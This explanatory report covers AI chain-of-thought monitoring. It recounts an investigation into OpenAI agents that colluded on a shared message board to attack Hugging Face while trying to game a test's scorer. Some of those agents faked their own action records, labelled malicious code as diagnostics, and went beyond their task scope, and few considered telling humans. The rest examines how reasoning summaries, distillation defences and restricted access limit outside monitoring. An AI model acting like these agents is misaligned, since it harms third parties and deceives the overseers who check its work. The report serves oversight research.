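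The June and July alerts came from a network scan and an outage, which can be detected without reading what an agent writes. The agents' reasoning contained plainer warnings. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A monitor reading that text as the agent wrote it would probably have flagged the run. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident, but it had left them off to measure the models' full hacking ability. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't let it assess the safeguards, so METR could not independently check that claim.

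### Three visits by METR and Redwood

According to a statement OpenAI (2026) updated on 29 July, the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate what the models did on the affected networks, and METR and Redwood to assess the models' behaviour.

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first visit, at the end of July, they began with about 80 transcripts and then received about 200 more. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The transcripts included raw chains of thought, but the researchers told OpenAI they couldn't yet draw confident conclusions. A later check showed that this set covered only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack.

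For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied a much broader set of transcripts, chosen by searching for agents that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To test how complete the set was, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. It found the action for 93 messages and linked six more to an agent in the set.

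The researchers learned only on this visit, from the broader set, that one agent had organized much of the cheating research and that some agents had faked parts of their own records. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' collective aims "shifted greatly" during the visit. Reading the complete reasoning of each agent in a small sample hadn't been enough to understand the plan, because it was spread over hundreds of runs.

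The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from tool outputs that had shown an agent the current time. When METR tested this method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, though a few estimates were off by hours.

### Answers or information about the scorer

OpenAI's early explanation for the attack, as The Decoder summarized it in July, was that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. They searched Hugging Face for private datasets related to their tasks and downloaded some, which fits that explanation. But METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

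Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. So they looked for a way to make their cheating pass that check, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

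An investigator who knew only how OpenAI really scored the test would have had trouble guessing this motive, because agents that already had the answers had no obvious reason to attack another company for information about scoring. Their behaviour makes sense only given their false belief, which they discussed in their reasoning and messages.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

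| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

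The first two counts are too close to settle the question. METR's conclusion depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of each agent by main motive. It classified about 60% as trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of an earlier run might contain both a solution and a clue about scoring. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. Agents that joined in one busy hour may also have had different motives from those that started the attack.

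The agents' behaviour provides some independent support. Several accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to give the others information about the scorer. An agent seeking only the answer to its own task would have had little reason to help the others.

The messages are also useful evidence, and reading them doesn't require access to the chain of thought. Agents posted them through tool calls, so an action-only monitor like the one in OpenAI's December 2025 study would have had access to them. Some messages mention the feared check directly. METR didn't repeat its classification without the reasoning, so nobody knows how many of the 100 motives it could have identified from actions and messages alone. Someone with access to the transcripts could run that comparison fairly easily.

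### Establishing an action and establishing a motive

An investigator needs a reliable record to establish what an agent did. Hugging Face's server logs and OpenAI's records of tool calls can confirm each other, and neither depends on what the agent was thinking. Establishing why the agent acted means choosing between motives that may lead to the same action. If an agent downloads a private dataset, the log entry is the same whether the agent wants an answer or a clue about the scorer.

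An investigator could use tool calls and network logs to establish which systems the agents entered, what they took and when. With the messages as well, the investigator could tell that the agents were coordinating. These records could also reveal some deception. One agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face labeled as temporary diagnostics, and comparing the label with the code shows that the label was false.

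Other conclusions needed the reasoning, or were much stronger with it. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which is good evidence that they hadn't misunderstood their instructions. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and then continued. Another agent recognized the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. That agent would look the same in the network logs as one that had never found the opportunity.

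The agents' actions show that none of them alerted a human to the attack, and their reasoning also shows that few considered it. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it.

The agents' motive affects what OpenAI should fix. If they had mainly wanted answers, protecting the answers better might have removed much of their incentive to break in. METR's account suggests that the impossible tasks and the agents' false belief about the scorer mattered more. Hugging Face would have had to secure the same systems either way.

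In September, press reports said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra with a method that could hide more of its reasoning. Greenblatt then said that not having chain-of-thought transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo. He was arguing against the method, but he had also done most of the transcript analysis and was in a good position to judge. If the agents had acted without written reasoning, as some did in AISI's tests, his team would still have had the messages and actions, but much less evidence about what individual agents knew or intended.

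### How far METR trusted the record

The record of actions wasn't fully reliable. Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, some found ways to make a tool call or its output look different from what had happened. METR found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. One of its earlier searches for deception had missed the faking entirely.

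METR found no evidence that agents had tried to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer. The reasoning in this incident may therefore have been more trustworthy than parts of the action record, though it could still be incomplete or unfaithful. METR also found that agents wrote about avoiding detection by humans only rarely and weakly, but this is limited evidence of their intentions because agents don't always write them down.

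Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found that Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, much as monitors in the sabotage tests accepted agents' explanations. For example, its account of the mislabelled code didn't make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that Sol was lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

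METR also couldn't question the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR had to request data from OpenAI because it couldn't search the company's systems directly. Most of the transcripts it received were missing some activity, and METR estimates that the set covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agreement excluded the agents' use of message boards during training in May and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so METR can't say whether the same motives explain those events.

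OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions to help keep AI companies willing to invite outside investigators, but it stands by its findings.

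METR is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It expects Sol's analysis to contain errors that nobody has caught.

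## What AI products show outsiders, and what that prevents them from measuring

METR and Redwood could read raw reasoning from the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them to. A customer who runs GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, gets its tool calls and at most a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic and Google also withhold the raw text, so independent researchers have to study most of the leading models through summaries or actions alone.

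### What a user gets back

Software uses these models through an application programming interface (API), which takes requests and returns the model's replies. Along with a reply, a company can return the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, an encrypted copy, or none of it.

OpenAI returns no readable reasoning by default. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that covers GPT-5.5, customers can ask for a summary and an encrypted copy, but not the raw text. A monitor can't read the encrypted copy, which the customer's software sends back with its next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

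Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, describes a similar policy. The API returns only the final output unless the customer asks for summaries, and each block of reasoning carries an encrypted signature. Agent Studio, Google's web tool for businesses, displays summaries by default. Google Cloud's *Thinking* first calls this display the "full thinking process" and later, more accurately, "abbreviated output".

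Anthropic's default for displaying reasoning depends on the model, which is why accounts of it disagree. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, the default is a summary for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and every model from Claude 5 onwards, the default is "omitted", which gives the customer a block containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning but no readable text. Customers can switch to summaries, but no setting returns the raw text.

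An older reference page may have added to the confusion. In April 2026, the page for one of Anthropic's software libraries gave "summarized" as the default and mentioned no exceptions, though Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, from the same month, already listed Mythos Preview as an exception. The reference page also described summarized thinking as "returned normally", which a reader could easily take to mean the raw text.

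By contrast, anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model gets everything it writes because no company filters the output first. OpenAI's open-weight family, gpt-oss, provides raw reasoning for analysis and safety research, according to *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. OpenAI advises companies that host gpt-oss to pass the raw text to developers but not to show it to the public.

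| Models | Readable reasoning by default | On request | Raw text available |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | None | Summary | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and other Claude 4 models before them | Summary | Customer can turn it off | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and all later Claude models | None | Summary | No |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3, through the API | None | Summary | No |
| gpt-oss, run on the user's own hardware | Raw text | Not needed | Yes |

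A model may have reasoned even when the response contains no reasoning text. Software can usually tell whether Claude reasoned, because the response includes an empty block when Anthropic omitted the text and no block when the model skipped reasoning. Google attaches a signature even when the model barely reasons, so a block without a summary may mean only that there was little to summarize. AISI's experience with missing summaries suggests that a monitor needs to distinguish these cases.

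### How access has narrowed

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models released that May returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss with its reasoning visible, but kept the reasoning of its commercial models hidden.

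By April 2026, Anthropic had stopped returning even a summary of the reasoning by default for Mythos Preview, and every Anthropic model since has had the same default. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made it harder for users to get the raw text by asking the model. On several recent Claude models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused.

OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks that tried to recover a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attacks targeting reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

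Stronger defences against extraction also remove an unofficial source of evidence. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* could compare Claude's summaries with its hidden reasoning only because it found a way to recover the hidden text. If such methods stop working, outsiders will have to rely on the companies to report what their summaries leave out.

### The companies' reasons for hiding it

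The companies give several reasons for withholding raw reasoning, and most make sense for ordinary customers. Raw reasoning can contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions that a business gave the model. OpenAI therefore has a summarizing model review the text and block harmful content before users see it.

That filter can make monitoring harder. If an agent's reasoning includes a plan to trick an employee into giving up a password, a filter that hides the plan from the user could also remove the best evidence of it. In AISI's July incident, the refusal by Mythos 5's summarizer was alarming enough to serve as a warning, but a rewrite that smoothed over the reasoning might not have been.

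Hiding the reasoning may also help the company's own monitors. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space in which training doesn't punish the model for what it thinks. If customers could read the raw text, the company would be under pressure to train the model to keep it polite. Baker and colleagues found that an agent penalized for its reasoning kept cheating but stopped stating its intention. OpenAI cited the option of monitoring o1's reasoning, along with user experience and competitive advantage, as reasons for hiding it.

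Anthropic returns summaries instead of raw text to prevent misuse. Its main reason for omitting the summaries is that the visible answer starts sooner when the server doesn't have to send them first. That is a weak reason to omit them from a monitored run, because the customer pays for the hidden reasoning either way and the delay usually doesn't matter for monitoring.

The reason OpenAI now stresses most is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation is common and has legitimate uses, but the companies object when someone distills their models without permission, particularly if the student gains dangerous abilities without the teacher's safeguards. For example, someone could train a student on the teacher's harmless programming work and then use it for cyberattacks that the teacher would have refused to help with.

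The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, considers the copying of reasoning one of the most urgent forms of this threat. Its members have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but there is good evidence that people are trying to copy reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had disrupted a large campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over suspected distillation.

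### What a student model gains from the raw text

In an internal study published in November 2026, OpenAI tested how much a model's raw reasoning helps someone copy it. It trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. The other learned from what users normally see, which is the final answers, the reasoning summaries and the exchanges with tools.

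After this first stage, the student trained on exact reasoning usually did better. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Afterwards, the student trained on exact reasoning was ahead only when both could use the most computing tested to answer, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of abilities useful in cyberattacks.

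The first result is evidence that the summaries, together with everything else a user sees, leave out information that is useful for learning. They may still include what a monitor needs. A student benefits from seeing many small steps, such as why the teacher tried one fix before another, while a monitor may need only one sentence, like the billing agent's admission.

Some of the difference between the students may also come from style. A student trained on long reasoning may learn to reason at length, which would help it when it has plenty of compute and hurt it when it has little. That would explain why the students' ranking reversed after further training. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by training a third student on summaries padded to the length of the originals.

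The bigger problem for the distillation argument is that a student can learn a lot without the raw text. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. They also trained the students on some of their own earlier outputs, to stop them drifting too far from their original behaviour. When allowed to reason again, the students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher.

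On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a small student model's success rate rose from 7% to 18% when it learned only from the actions of an open Qwen model. Adding short summaries of the Qwen model's reasoning raised it to 35%. When the same student learned from the visible outputs and summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, its success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

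Hiding the raw reasoning text doesn't prevent distillation, but it may slow it down. Kopiczko and colleagues couldn't test this because they couldn't train a student on Luna's hidden reasoning for comparison. OpenAI's study is better evidence on whether hiding the text slows distillation, and its results are mixed.

The Qwen results also complicate the case for summaries as a compromise. Summaries nearly doubled the student's success rate compared with actions alone, so a company worried about copying has a reason to withhold them too. If it did, customers would have no readable reasoning, and any monitor they ran would be limited to actions.

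These arguments against public access to the raw text are much weaker against giving it to a few evaluators. According to the Frontier Model Forum, what a student model learns depends partly on how many of the teacher model's outputs the copier can get. A copier therefore wants as many outputs as possible, while an evaluator can learn a lot from a few thousand runs on tasks chosen for the evaluation.

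### An unmonitorable model or a lossy summary

If an outside researcher gives a monitor only reasoning summaries and the monitor catches few bad runs, the agent may have written little about its misbehaviour, or it may have written plenty that the summarizer left out. The researcher can't tell which, because the summaries look the same in both cases.

A simple formula shows the problem:

share of bad runs that the summaries reveal = *r* × *k*

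Here *r* is the share of bad runs in which the raw reasoning reveals the misbehaviour, and *k* is the share of those in which the summary keeps the revealing part. If the summaries reveal the misbehaviour in 40% of bad runs, *r* could be 80% and *k* 50%. The agent would then be fairly easy to monitor, and the developer's internal monitor, which reads the raw text, might work well, but the developer should fix the summarizer. Or *r* could be 40% and *k* 100%. The summaries would then keep the revealing part every time, and the developer should look at how it trained the agent, because the raw reasoning reveals too little.

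Since *k* can't exceed 100%, the outsider's result does give a minimum for *r*. If the summaries reveal 40% of bad runs, the raw reasoning reveals at least 40%. This assumes that the summarizer never clarifies the original. It could when the raw text is as compressed as GPT-6 Astra's, and a monitor might then do better with the summary than with the original.

Comparisons over time are even harder because companies change the summarizers as well as the models. OpenAI lets customers ask for the most detailed summarizer available, but which one they get depends on the model. A researcher who tests two models with the same setting may therefore be comparing two summarizers.

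On Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the reasoning text are more detailed than the rest, but on Mythos Preview the summarizer starts condensing immediately. If an agent reveals its plan in its opening lines, a monitor could catch it on an older model and miss it on Mythos Preview, even if the original reasoning were identical.

Several recent Claude models write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When a customer asks for summaries, Anthropic's API returns summaries of these updates in the same kind of block as summaries of the reasoning, and software can't tell them apart. A researcher might then read what an agent wrote for its user and mistake it for reassuring reasoning. In OpenAI's experiment with follow-up questions, models revealed more in their chains of thought than in their replies, which suggests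 that this mistake matters.

Outsiders can still measure how much a model reasons, because OpenAI and Google report the number of hidden reasoning tokens so that customers can check their bills. In an example in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. These counts can reveal a real change in monitorability, because most of GPT-6 Astra's decline in OpenAI's tests came from short or empty chains of thought. But two chains of equal length can contain very different amounts of evidence.

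Tests on summaries are still useful to a company that will use the model as a customer. The company's own monitor will read those summaries, so it is more important for the company to know how well this works than why. The reasons matter most to researchers and regulators who want to know whether models are becoming harder to monitor, or whether a developer's internal monitoring deserves trust.

### Findings about models that people no longer use

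Even OpenAI could compare its models only with others whose raw reasoning it could get. In December 2025, it chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model trained on a larger one's reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ten months old by then, and Anthropic had released several newer models whose full reasoning OpenAI couldn't include. Arike and colleagues also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other older models in their 2026 study of how monitors respond to different views.

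Those studies can still show how monitors behave, since a monitor that accepts a bad excuse from an old model may well accept one from a new model. The studies are less useful for estimating how often current agents reveal what they are doing, because that seems to be changing quickly. Taylor and colleagues found that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, so results from older models are probably too optimistic.

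Open-weight models help because anyone can repeat a test on them with the raw reasoning text. But Kopiczko and colleagues point out that the strongest models are closed, and AISI's results suggest that the strongest models are also the most able to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Researchers can measure the effect of summaries precisely on an open model and still not know how well Anthropic's summarizer works on Claude.

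Some tests can't be run on summaries. CoT-Control, an open-source test suite from OpenAI, measures whether a model can follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought. For instance, the model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model can't easily shape its reasoning to suit a monitor. But if the word is missing from a summary, an outsider can't tell whether the model avoided it or the summarizer left it out.

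### Raw reasoning with conditions attached

Evaluators who get raw reasoning may not be free to choose which models monitor it. For its tests of GPT-5, METR agreed to OpenAI's request to monitor the raw text only with OpenAI's models. According to Exame (2026), AISI accepted a similar request, which OpenAI described as temporary, and said the restriction had made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

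OpenAI was probably worried about confidentiality. If AISI had used Claude as its monitor, it would have had to send OpenAI's hidden reasoning to Anthropic's model, perhaps on Anthropic's servers. But an evaluator could address that concern without using an OpenAI monitor by running an open-weight model on its own computers. That monitor might be weaker, but it would provide a second opinion from a model with different training.

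The restriction makes an evaluation less effective because the evaluator can't use another developer's model, even if that model would do the job better. AISI also warned that related models may share blind spots. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was monitoring GPT-6 Astra in the AISI test where the monitor did worse when given the reasoning.

Comparing agents from different companies also becomes harder. Suppose AISI uses an OpenAI monitor on an OpenAI agent and catches 85% of bad runs, then uses a Google monitor on a Google agent and catches 70%. The OpenAI agent might be easier to monitor, or the OpenAI monitor might be better. Normally AISI would find out which by using one monitor on both agents, but nobody could do that with raw reasoning if every developer let only its own monitors read it.

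Restricted access also limits how many people can check a result. When METR corrected its catch rates for GPT-5 in 2026, it could go back to its own data, but another group would have needed its own agreement with OpenAI to repeat the comparison with raw reasoning. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's raw reasoning comes from privileged access. But the company decides who gets that access and on what terms, so a critical evaluator has reason to worry about losing it.

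### Letting evaluators work inside the company

On-site review avoids sending the raw text anywhere. METR and Redwood tried it at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in a pilot separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

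The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. The system runs inside the company, so nobody testing the models through the API could have examined it. On-site access lets evaluators check things that even complete raw reasoning wouldn't reveal, such as whether the monitor receives the records it is supposed to read.

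OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Readers therefore have to trust that the redactions were reasonable. METR and Redwood expect more transparency next time.

AI companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who has read their code might later work for a rival. Accompanied visits and company devices reduce that risk but make it expensive to host more than a few people. The pilot had one researcher from each organisation and three weeks, so it couldn't have covered everything.

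On a similar visit, evaluators could measure how much the summaries lose. They could run the comparison missing from SHUSHCAST, with one monitor judging the same runs once from raw text and once from summaries, and publish only the catch rates and false alarm rates. Those numbers would reveal almost nothing that could help someone copy the model, and other researchers could use them to interpret their own results with summaries.

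### Tests that developers run themselves

A developer can also measure this without giving outsiders access to the raw reasoning, by running tests that researchers have published on its own models and reporting the scores. OpenAI has released most of its monitorability tests and has reported CoT-Control results in its system cards since GPT-5.4 Thinking. That model followed instructions about its reasoning 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

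Such figures are easier to interpret alongside results for other companies' models. The study that introduced CoT-Control, by OpenAI and university researchers, tested more than 13 models, with scores ranging from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If each company reported only on its own models, using its own version of the test, readers would have trouble knowing whether 0.3% was unusual.

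Publishing tests also lets outsiders find mistakes in them. The LessWrong critics ran OpenAI's "impossible" coding tasks on an open-weight DeepSeek model and discovered that some had honest solutions. They didn't need access to any of OpenAI's hidden reasoning. This may be the strongest argument for publishing the tests even when only developers can run them on the most capable models.

The weakness is that the developer does its own scoring. It chooses which monitor to use, how to set the threshold and which failed tests to leave out. It might also accidentally train a model on public tests. Requiring every developer to use the same open-weight monitor, which each could run on its own computers, would remove the choice of monitor and make scores comparable between companies. Evaluators could then visit occasionally and check the reported scores by rerunning a random sample of the tests,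 which would take them far less time than running the whole suite.

### A legal right of access

All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent, and current AI rules do little to change that. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews three sets of rules that set a threshold for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A United States order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶. The British approach is less prescriptive and has no statutory force. None of the thresholds creates a duty concerning what a model does in use, which is when it writes its reasoning.

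The AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to help. But the power belongs to the regulator, so an academic who wants to repeat a study of monitors can't use it. The Act also doesn't specifically mention reasoning text, so it could be disputed whether a summary would satisfy a request.

Ansari lists 20 methods for governing AI while it is in use, seven of them for verification, including chain-of-thought monitorability. Rules would need a reliable way to measure monitorability, and experts don't yet agree on how close that is. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 methods and disagreed with Ansari on two. One was monitorability, which the second rater considered one step further from ready than Ansari did.

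A broad right to see raw reasoning would also create risks. Records of real use can contain customers' private information, and each extra copy gives someone another chance to steal the text for distillation. Lawmakers could avoid much of this risk by granting access only to reasoning from test runs and letting accredited evaluators read it on the company's premises.

They could instead require developers to report results, such as a specified monitor's catch rates with raw reasoning, with summaries and with actions alone. This would probably be the better rule as models write less reasoning, because a right to read the chain of thought is little use when there isn't one, as in some of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. A reporting rule would still cover those runs, and the missing reasoning would lower the reported catch rate.
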